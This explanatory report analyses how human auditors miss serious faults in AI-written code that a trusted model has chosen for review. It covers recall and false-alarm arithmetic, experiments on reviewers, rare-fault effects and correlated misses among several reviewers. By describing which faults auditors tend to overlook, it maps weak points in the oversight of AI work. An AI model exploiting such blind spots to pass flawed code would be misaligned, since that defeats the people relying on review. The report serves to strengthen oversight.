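# Fallible Human Auditors of AI-Written Code: Several Reviewers, Staged Escalation and Tools That Mark Suspicious Code

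## What auditors do and what it means to assume that they never miss a fault

An auditor of AI-written code is a person who examines a change that an AI system has made to a program and decides whether it contains a serious fault, such as a security hole or an error that destroys data. The job grew out of code review, in which one programmer reads another's proposed change before it joins the shared program. Code reviewers comment on naming, style and design as well as errors, but auditors decide only whether there is a serious fault, and a change they flag is not added to the program. They read the new and deleted lines, work out what the surrounding code does with them, and sometimes run the program.

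Few AI-written changes get such a reading, because AI systems produce them faster than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that AI systems at one company came to write about 90% of pull requests (packaged proposals to change a program). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company kept pace by having work bypass human review, and late in the period it did this through AI review and automatic approval.

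Public code looks similar. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in the better-known repositories on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, and found no recorded review on 61% of them. A human took part in reviewing about 16%, and roughly a third of the human comments were commands to an AI agent or to automated build tools. The share that humans check is probably higher, because a maintainer can read and accept a change without recording a review. It is also unclear whether AI authorship discourages human review, since in repositories that also took human-written pull requests, people joined the review of about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

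In the arrangement considered here, an organisation that cannot audit every code change uses a trusted model to choose which ones to audit. A trusted model is an AI model that its operators judge unlikely to work against them, and it is usually weaker than the model that writes the code. It scores each change for suspicion, and the few changes with the highest scores form the audit queue. The rest are merged without human review.

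Auditors can also choose work by its importance or novelty, by automated signs that nobody has reviewed it, or at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes giving auditors these options and a fixed budget to check whether people still understand the research that AI systems do for them. Some developers now also use AI to decide what to review first. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to prioritize changes and 13% to prioritize pull requests.

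### The perfect-auditor assumption

The perfect-auditor assumption is that an auditor finds every serious fault in the changes he or she looks at. Published evaluations have either made this assumption or used a stronger AI model in place of the human. Gan and Gan (2026) point out the assumption in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, and Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model in one experiment in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*.

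Gibbs and colleagues openly assume that an audit always ends in the right answer. They ask when an organisation should pay an expert to check an AI system's decision, and they develop methods that keep the share of errors nobody audits close to a chosen limit, α, with as few audits as possible. Let *e* = 1 if a decision is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *H* = 1 if someone audits it and 0 otherwise. The error that survives is *e*(1 − *H*), which under their assumption is zero whenever an audit takes place. They leave the problem of auditors who make mistakes to future work.

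Assuming that auditors never miss a fault lets researchers measure how well a score picks out bad decisions without having to account for auditors' mistakes. In some tasks the assumption is true by definition. When Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on screening unsafe responses from language models, they defined unsafe responses by human annotators' scores, so the human verdict could not be wrong within the experiment. But whether a code change leaks passwords depends on what the program does when it runs, so an auditor can approve a change that is unsafe.

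Replacing the human auditor with a model has a similar effect. In one experiment, smaller models attached short descriptive labels to sentences from interviews, and GPT-5.2 graded the labels in the auditor's place. The methods came close to their error targets, with GPT-5.2's grades counted as the truth. This is evidence about how the methods select cases, but the experiment did not measure how many bad labels a person would have missed.

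### The share of flawed changes caught

Two rates describe a real auditor. Recall is the share of the seriously flawed changes put before a reviewer that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags. If *q* is the share of all flawed changes that reach an auditor and *r* is the auditor's recall, then

share of flawed changes caught = *q* × *r*

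The perfect-auditor assumption sets *r* to 1, which leaves *q* alone to decide the result. (An auditor who is always correct also has a false-alarm rate of 0.)

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. An AI system makes 10,000 changes, of which 10 are seriously flawed. The trusted model sends 200 changes to audit, including 8 of the flawed ones, so *q* is 0.8. One auditor spends an hour on each, with a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Half of the flawed changes are easy to detect and half are hard, with four of each in the audit queue. The auditor flags an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.3.

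A perfect auditor catches 8 of the 10 flawed changes. The real auditor catches 4.8 on average (3.6 easy ones and 1.2 hard ones), so the share caught falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The real auditor also stops about 19 of the 192 sound changes in the queue, so only one flag in five marks a real fault. Finding each fault takes about 42 hours of auditing, compared with 25 for a perfect auditor. If a single serious fault in the finished program is enough to do damage, the average overstates the protection the auditor provides, because the chance of finding all eight is about 1 in 190, assuming that success on one change does not affect success on the next.

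Of the 5.2 flawed changes that get through on average, the auditor reviews and misses 3.2, of which 2.8 are hard. The other 2 never reach the queue, so a better audit can't catch them. Additional reviewers, escalation to specialists and tools that mark suspicious code all act on *r*, and even with *r* at 1 the arrangement catches only 8 in 10 flawed changes. To catch the remaining 2, the organisation needs a longer queue or a trusted model that ranks changes better.

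It is easy to describe those two changes in a way that makes them sound negligible. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with choosing AI answers for review, separates the share of errors that reviewers get to see from the error rate among the answers released unreviewed, and gives an identity that connects them:

error rate among unreviewed items = π × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *b*)

Here π is the error rate among all items and *b* is the share that goes to review. In the invented case π is 0.001 and *b* is 0.02, and the result is about 0.0002, or 2 flawed changes among the 9,800 that nobody audited. A rate of one in 4,900 looks reassuring, unlike a review queue that misses a fifth of all serious faults. Both figures count the same two changes, so neither adds evidence to the other.

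An organisation can also use the formula to decide where to spend. Raising *q* by 0.1 puts one more flawed change in the queue, but the real auditor finds it only 60% of the time, so the audit catches 0.6 more flawed changes on average. Raising *r* by 0.1 catches 0.8 more. Someone who assumed the auditor was perfect would expect the same increase in *q* to catch one more flawed change, and would see no benefit in improving the audit.

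The recall in the formula must be the auditor's recall on the flawed changes that reach the queue, and a trusted model may not select easy and hard ones evenly. Suppose the model flags all five easy ones but only three of the hard ones. The auditor's recall on that queue is then about 0.68, and the expected number caught rises to 5.4. If the queue instead holds three easy and five hard ones, the expected number drops to 4.2, although the auditor's skill and *q* are the same in both cases. A recall measured on a different set of faults can therefore be too high or too low.

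Recall can also change over time. Gan and Gan treat the auditor's accuracy as a skill that the organisation has to maintain, and they note that safety can decline even if the selecting model and the number of audits stay the same. An auditor who misses faults also weakens the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues. If at most a share α of errors escapes audit and the auditor finds a share *r* of the rest, the share of errors that gets through can be as high as 1 − (1 − α)*r*. With α at 0.2 and *r* at 0.6, that is 52%. The organisation's records would hardly show this, because every fault the auditor misses is recorded as a sound decision.

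### Why a stricter reviewer raises both rates

An auditor can nearly always raise recall by flagging more freely, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, explains why. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screeners. Inspecting a bag leaves the screener with a single impression of how strong the evidence for a threat is. Bags with a threat tend to give stronger impressions than bags without, but the two ranges overlap. The screener sets a threshold, called the criterion, and reports a threat when the evidence exceeds it. Because of the overlap, no threshold separates all the dangerous bags from all the harmless ones.

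The same holds for a person who reads code. Some sound changes look odd and some flawed ones look ordinary, so a strict auditor, who flags on weaker evidence, catches more of the flawed changes but also flags more of the sound ones. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, which applies the theory to doctors deciding whether to refer patients who may have cancer, likewise says that hits and false alarms both fall when the criterion is raised and rise when it is lowered.

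The theory has a measure of skill that does not depend on the threshold, and Gan and Gan use it for human checking:

*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. A reviewer who cannot tell flawed changes from sound ones has a *d*′ of 0. The auditor in the invented case has a *d*′ of 2.56 on easy faults and 0.76 on hard ones. The table keeps both values fixed and varies only the threshold. Its figures, like the case, are illustrative.

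| False-alarm rate | Recall, easy faults | Recall, hard faults | Recall overall | Flawed changes caught (of 8) | Sound changes stopped (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 38 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 7.1 | 96 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7.9 | 173 |

Doubling the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.20 catches 0.9 more flawed changes and stops 19 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile where faults are dangerous and rework takes little time. To reach a recall of 0.99, the auditor would have to stop nine in ten sound changes, and an organisation willing to accept that could reject the whole queue and save the 200 hours. Gan and Gan find a larger gain in a model with one kind of error, where raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection from 50.0% to 78.9%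 with no change in skill. Their result is also a calculation, and it assumes that impressions of flawed and sound cases both follow normal curves of equal width. They recommend testing that assumption before relying on *d*′.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the trade-off on real code, with AI models as the auditors. The models audited 110 short programs that passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 programs that passed both. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the share of defective programs it flagged by 30.9 percentage points and the share of correct programs it flagged by 20.7 points.

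Dong also compared two models and found that which one looked better depended on the threshold. When only findings that the model graded as serious enough to block the program counted, the stronger model's recall was 26.4 points lower than the other's, though it flagged only 3.3% of correct programs against 16.0%. When any finding counted, the stronger model had higher recall, 59.1% against 34.5%, but also a higher false-alarm rate, 34.0% against 19.3%. The second comparison was exploratory, and the models ran with different sampling settings, so these results don't establish which model is better. They do show that recall means little without the false-alarm rate. The shifts may not be the same size for human auditors.

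### Gap closed

Comparing ways to improve an audit takes a common scale. Let *r* be the recall of one real auditor and *r*′ the recall of the audit after some change in its design. Then

gap closed = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The denominator is the difference in recall between the real auditor and a perfect one, and the numerator is the increase in recall from the new design. A design that raises recall from 0.6 to 0.8 has a gap closed of 0.5. In the invented case, it catches 6.4 flawed changes instead of 4.8, and the additional 1.6 are half of the 3.2 that the auditor used to miss.

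Research on code security already uses this kind of figure. *SPLASH* (2026) tests methods for picking a secure program from several that an AI model has written for the same task. With six candidates a random pick is secure 54.0% of the time and the best method's pick about 74%, which the paper describes as closing 46% of the gap to a perfect pick. (The two percentages on their own give about 44%.)

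The gap closed does not reflect how many flawed changes never reach the queue. Since *q* multiplies the catch of the real auditor, the improved audit and the perfect audit alike, it cancels out, and a gap closed of 1 still leaves 2 of the 10 flawed changes outside the queue. The measure also does not show how many more flaws an improvement catches. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the gap, as does going from 0.6 to 0.8, but in a queue with 8 flawed changes the first improvement catches only 0.4 more of them and the second catches 1.6 more. The formula also ignores false alarms, so the auditor in the last row of the table reaches a gap closed of about 0.97 with no gain in skill, by stopping 173 of the 192 sound changes.

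## How often human reviewers miss serious faults in code

The recall of 0.6 in the invented case was an assumption. In experiments where mostly experienced developers reviewed code with a known fault, the share who found it on a first review ranged from 3% to 68%, depending mainly on the kind of fault and on what the researchers told them to look for.

Reviews devoted to security also miss faults. When a research team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit), none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which would happen if some flagged code on weaker evidence than others. The number of vulnerabilities a reviewer finds may therefore partly reflect how much evidence they need before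 reporting one.

### The effect of asking for security faults

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how much the instructions reviewers receive affect the share of faults they find. They recruited 150 people online; 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily. Everyone read the same 160 lines of Java, which let users register for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both faults, so a specialist could be expected to find them.

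One group received no special instruction. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and defined "vulnerability" for them. Two of these groups also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with 7 chosen to fit the change.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
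| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper describes reviewers given the instruction as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (finds divided by misses). Adding the instruction takes less effort than most other improvements to an audit. On its own, it raised recall for the two faults combined from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half, and closed 0.47 of the gap to full recall.

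An auditor needs to find only one of the two faults to stop the change. Among reviewers without the instruction, 8 of 33 (24%) found at least one, compared with 84 of 117 (72%) in the three groups with the instruction. The other 33 reviewers in those three groups missed both faults, but only about 24 would have done so if finding one fault were independent of finding the other. Some reviewers were evidently more skilled or more thorough than others, so an audit's recall depends partly on who reviews the change.

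Because every participant reviewed a flawed change, the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Dong found that a comparable instruction to AI models raised both recall and false alarms, and some of the gain among people may likewise come from flagging more freely. Participants' explanations suggest that attention also mattered. Those who missed the password in the log and had not received the instruction most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. Three people said that finding the MD5 fault was not their responsibility.

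Developers don't usually seem to focus on security when they review code. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when they described what they focus on in a review. Miss rates from ordinary code review therefore probably overstate how often an auditor with a narrower task would miss the same faults.

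Neither checklist produced a significant further gain, even though both included questions that pointed to the two faults. The groups of 35 to 41 people were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a few participants ignored the list or read it only after their review. A question can also direct reviewers to the right line without giving them the knowledge to judge it. One participant with a checklist, for example, considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice.

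### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

An earlier experiment shows how much recognition matters. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to Java code for managing employees' vacations, without telling them the study was about security. The change had two versions, and in both the program failed to check what a user had entered.

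The first version allowed SQL injection because the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command. An attacker could type text that changed what the command did. In the second version, an employee could buy a negative number of vacation days, and the program would then pay the employee instead of charging them. Reviewers could see in the change the code they needed to spot each fault and work out how to exploit it.

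Of 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number fault. Textbooks teach SQL injection with a standard attack, and many reviewers recognized the pattern immediately, whereas they had to think of an attack themselves to see the other fault.

The researchers then warned participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 (46%) found it this time, as did 7 (13%) of the 52 who had missed the negative-number fault. Recall after both reviews was 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the negative-number fault. Some of this improvement may have come from the second reading, since no one reviewed the code a second time without a warning.

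Such a warning can't be true of every change in an audit queue, because most are sound. Even with the warning, two thirds of the reviewers never found the negative-number fault. Telling people to look harder helps much less when they don't know what the fault looks like.

Braz and colleagues (2021) also put an ordinary programming error in the change, partly to check whether participants were making an effort. About half found it, but finding it was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability, so carelessness alone does not explain the misses well. Eight people who missed the negative-number fault mistook the ordinary error for the vulnerability. In a real audit, a reviewer who makes this mistake might report the minor error and, once it is fixed, approve the change with the serious fault still in it.

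### What predicts a miss in a large project

The experiments used short changes to programs that the reviewers had never seen. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews from Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system. They compared 516 that caught a security defect with 374 that approved a change containing one.

These numbers do not establish a recall of 58%, because the researchers collected the catches and the misses separately. They found the catches by searching review comments for security-related words, and the misses by tracing later reports of security defects back to the changes that introduced them. Nobody knows how many each search overlooked. The comparison can still show how reviews that caught a defect differ from reviews that missed one, and the type of defect made a large difference.

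| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

A reviewer can often recognise the defects in the first two rows from a few lines of code. According to Paul and colleagues, finding the types that reviewers tended to miss requires running the program or understanding a larger part of it. Their data collection probably exaggerates some of the contrasts. Their search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which made it easy to collect cases where a reviewer had caught one, while a missed use might never be reported as a security defect. The many misses in input checking fit the result for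 the negative-number fault, but SQL injection belongs to the same broad type and most reviewers in the experiment found it.

Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching a defect. The strongest predictor was the number of folders a change touched, and each additional folder lowered the odds of a catch by about a quarter. The odds were 4.55 times as high when a change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers read such changes more carefully. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

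Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it, but those who had done more reviews across the project were slightly less likely to do so. Fatigue or haste could explain the second result, as could a need for skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience had no significant effect, while people who reviewed code frequently, or who thought about security when writing their own, did better. The two studies differ on whether frequent reviewing helps, but neither supports choosing auditors by seniority alone.

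How much extra time helps is less clear. In Chromium OS, longer reviews were more likely to catch a defect, but Paul and colleagues counted all the time from the start of a review until the change was merged or abandoned, including days when nobody was reading. Catching a defect also lengthens a review, because the author has to correct the change.

Braz and colleagues (2022) measured how long each review took. Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the password in the log, but time spent was not significantly related to finding the MD5 fault. This makes sense if finding the password takes careful reading and finding the MD5 fault takes prior knowledge. However, participants chose how long to spend, so the more careful ones may have taken longer. In a small pilot test of human auditors in 2025, 11 people made a total of 220 judgements, with 90 seconds for each. Their median accuracy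 was about 60%, where guessing would give about 50%, but the test's author considers the time limit much too short to show what auditors can do.

### When flawed changes are rare

Everyone in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues reviewed a flawed change, whereas auditors mostly see sound ones. In the invented case, 8 of the 200 queued changes (4%) are seriously flawed, and in practice the share could be much lower. This rarity may make auditors miss more of the flaws, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

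The effect comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it, finding that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025). Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of searches (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 2017). Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists and airport security officers among those affected, and notes that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

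The closest parallel to an audit queue is an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists. They added so few that only about 1% of the mammograms the specialists read showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

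The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one reader, so the missed cancers were visible to a specialist. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

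The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the laboratory, the specialists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them readier to report something doubtful. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that doctors should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. A cleaner comparison would be very difficult, because staff would immediately notice if half of a clinic's patients had cancer.

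The low-prevalence effect seems to come mostly from a higher threshold for reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by *d*′, did not change significantly. According to a leading explanation, they also stop searching sooner. The shift in threshold was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices. The average shift was large but may be overstated, because shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

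If auditors respond in the same way, they will stop fewer sound changes and miss more flawed ones. For example, if the invented auditor became strict enough about evidence to halve the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.05, recall averaged over the easy and the hard faults would drop from 0.60 to 0.50. Recall fell more in the mammography experiment, from 88% to 70%, or about 0.65 on the *z* scale. An equal fall on that scale would reduce the recall of the reviewers with the security instruction from 54% to about 29%, though this only illustrates how much could be at stake.

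The effect may not carry over to code. Caruso and colleagues combined comparisons that involved medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. Reading a program takes more reasoning than finding a shape, and some reviewers missed faults because they lacked knowledge, and they would have lacked it however common the faults were. But like the people in those searches, an auditor has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag and when to stop looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which could also affect someone who has just read fifty changes without faults.

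Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. Auditors seldom learn this, and they may never hear about a fault they missed, so the effect could be weaker for them. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to count milder cases as targets. An auditor who did this would flag more sound changes as serious faults became rarer. An organisation could find out which effect its own auditors show by placing known faults in their queue.

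### A realistic range for recall

Auditors know that they are looking for serious faults, so groups given a security instruction are a better guide to their recall than ordinary reviewers. Those groups found the two faults 46% to 68% of the time. After an explicit warning, recall was 81% for SQL injection and 32% for the negative-number fault. A recall of about 30% to 80% is therefore plausible for one attentive developer reading a short change, depending on the kind of fault. Without any instruction, the range is 3% to 65%.

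The security instruction and the type of fault affected recall by similar amounts. The instruction raised recall by 43 percentage points for the password in the log and by 40 for MD5. Before any warning, recall was 44 points higher for SQL injection than for the negative number. These studies have no comparable figure for review time, because none of them randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of it.

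Recall could well be lower in a real audit queue, where changes may be longer and spread over more directories, and most will be sound. The experiments by Braz and colleagues used faults that researchers had written into small programs, and AI-written code may contain a different mix of faults. The recall of 0.6 in the invented case is reasonable for well-known vulnerabilities in short changes, but 0.3 is a safer assumption for faults without a familiar pattern.

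## Several independent reviewers: the arithmetic and why their misses coincide

If one auditor finds only 60% of the serious faults in the queue, a second person can review the same changes. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on how often they miss the same faults. Even reviewers who work separately tend to miss the same faults, so a second reviewer usually adds less than they would if their misses were independent.

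### Three ways to combine verdicts

Under the any-flag rule, the organisation stops a change if at least one reviewer flags it, which is the same as requiring every reviewer to approve it. Under a majority rule, it stops the change if more than half flag it, and under a unanimity rule, only if all of them do.

Suppose that *k* reviewers each have recall *r*, and that whether one of them misses a fault has no bearing on whether the others do. All of them then miss a fault with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ, and all of them find it with probability *r*ᵏ, so

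recall under any-flag = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

recall under unanimity = *r*ᵏ

recall under a majority of three = 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³

The last formula adds the chance that exactly two of three reviewers flag the change to the chance that all three do. Replacing *r* in these formulas with a single reviewer's false-alarm rate gives the combined false-alarm rate. The table applies the formulas to the invented queue of 8 flawed and 192 sound changes, with a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 for each reviewer.

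| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flawed changes caught (of 8) | Sound changes stopped (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Any-flag, two reviewers | 0.84 | 0.19 | 6.7 | 36 |
| Any-flag, three reviewers | 0.94 | 0.27 | 7.5 | 52 |
| Majority of three | 0.65 | 0.03 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Unanimity, two reviewers | 0.36 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Unanimity, three reviewers | 0.22 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

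Only the any-flag rule raises recall much. With two reviewers the gap closed is 0.60 and with three it is 0.84, but the organisation stops two to three times as many sound changes. A majority of three mostly gets rid of false alarms. Requiring unanimity finds fewer faults than a single reviewer does, because a fault gets through if any one reviewer misses it.

### Why the misses coincide

These recall figures rest on the assumption that a fault one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the next reviewer to find. The experiments on code review make this doubtful. When 65% of reviewers find an SQL injection and 21% find a negative-number fault, a missed fault is more likely to be a negative-number fault, which the next reviewer will probably miss too.

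Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, in the hope that they will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Students at two universities wrote the programs and were told not to discuss the work.

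In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so attending the same university does not explain the result. The most experienced programmer of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others. For example, four people compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then produced wrong answers in borderline cases.

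Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen. They defined a function that gives, for each possible input, the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Later work calls this the difficulty function. Two programs written separately fail independently on any given input, but averaged over all inputs, they should fail together more often than independence predicts.

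Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins. Seeing one coin land tails is evidence that the condition favours tails, which makes tails more likely for the other coin even though neither influences the other.

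The argument carries over from people who write programs to people who look for faults in them, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed. Let θ(*i*) be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from some pool misses fault *i*. Two reviewers from the pool who work separately both miss it with probability θ(*i*)². Averaged over all faults, this gives

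chance that both miss = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over faults and Var for the variance, a measure of how widely difficulty is spread around its average. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the excess of coincident misses, that is, of faults that several reviewers all miss. A variance can't be negative, so for reviewers of the same kind, the assumption of independence always gives a result that is too good, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

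### How much a second reviewer really adds

In the invented queue, a reviewer misses easy faults with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.7, for an average miss rate of 0.4. Both probabilities are 0.3 away from that average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The chance that two such reviewers both miss a fault is therefore 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25. Their recall under the any-flag rule is 0.75, compared with 0.84 if their misses were independent, so they catch an average of 6.0 of the 8 flawed changes instead of 6.7.

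| Reviewers (any-flag rule) | Recall if misses were independent | Recall with easy and hard faults | Share of remaining faults that the last reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 30% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 30% |

If misses were independent, each additional reviewer would find 60% of the faults the others had missed. But seven in eight of the faults that one reviewer misses are hard, so a second reviewer finds only about 38% of what the first missed. From the third reviewer on, almost all the remaining faults are hard. It therefore takes six reviewers to reach the recall that three would reach under independence.

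A single reviewer could achieve some of that gain by flagging more changes. Two reviewers with independent false alarms together stop 19% of sound changes. According to the signal detection model, one reviewer who flagged enough changes to stop 19% of the sound ones would have a recall of about 0.70. So of the 15 percentage points of recall that the second reviewer adds, about 10 come from flagging more changes and only 5 from the additional reading.

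This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because false alarms coincide too, which lowers the pair's combined false-alarm rate. Some sound changes look odd to almost everybody. Suppose each reviewer flags one tenth of the sound changes with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.05. Each reviewer's false-alarm rate is still 0.10, but two reviewers under the any-flag rule stop about 17% of sound changes, rather than the 19% expected if their false alarms were independent.

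The size of the variance among real faults is unknown. The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues compared only two faults. If a queue held equal numbers of each, one reviewer would have a recall of 0.43 and two would reach 0.63. Independence predicts 0.68 for two reviewers, so the shortfall is about half as large as in the invented case. Two faults can't represent everything in a real queue, and the average hides a big difference between them. An organisation would need three such reviewers to have at least a 90% chance of finding the SQL injection, and ten for the negative-number fault. Adding reviewers won't help if nobody in the pool has the knowledge to recognise a fault.

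### Why a majority can do worse than one reviewer

Coincident misses do more damage under a majority rule. In the invented queue, a majority of three finds 97% of the easy faults but only 22% of the hard ones, so its recall is 0.594, slightly lower than one reviewer's. With five reviewers, recall falls to 0.577. A very large panel would find every easy fault and no hard ones, for a recall of 0.5.

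If reviewers err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Eckhardt and Lee point out that being right more than half the time is not enough when some faults are harder to find than others. For any fault that more than half of the pool would miss, a larger panel makes the majority more likely to miss it. Such faults may well be common. The negative-number fault and the password in the log are both examples, even among reviewers who were given a warning or a security instruction.

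Majority voting is still useful because it stops only about 3% of sound changes, which leaves room for reviewers to flag on weaker evidence. If each of the three did so until their own false-alarm rate was about 0.2, the majority would stop about 10% of sound changes, the same as one ordinary auditor, and its recall would be about 0.72. This again assumes that the signal detection model holds and that false alarms don't coincide. An organisation gets none of this benefit if it adopts majority voting but leaves its reviewers' thresholds unchanged.

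In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models to legal questions was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have told from the votes alone which dissenters to believe. Someone auditing code is in a better position, because a single flag can be enough reason to stop a change and investigate, though the organisation then has to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

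A larger panel of similar AI models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of AI judges provides little more than two independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models that reviewed 150 code samples and found that they largely detected the same bugs. None of the five reported anything on 19 samples. Combining two models' findings mainly added the second one's false alarms. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that three AI reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of 1,088 planted faults. All three missed the same 28 faults (2.6%), about 16 times the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent.

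### Choosing reviewers who differ

AI models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). People who learned the same techniques and read code in the same way may also share more errors. If so, an organisation could gain more by adding a reviewer with different training and methods than by adding another good reviewer who resembles the ones it has.

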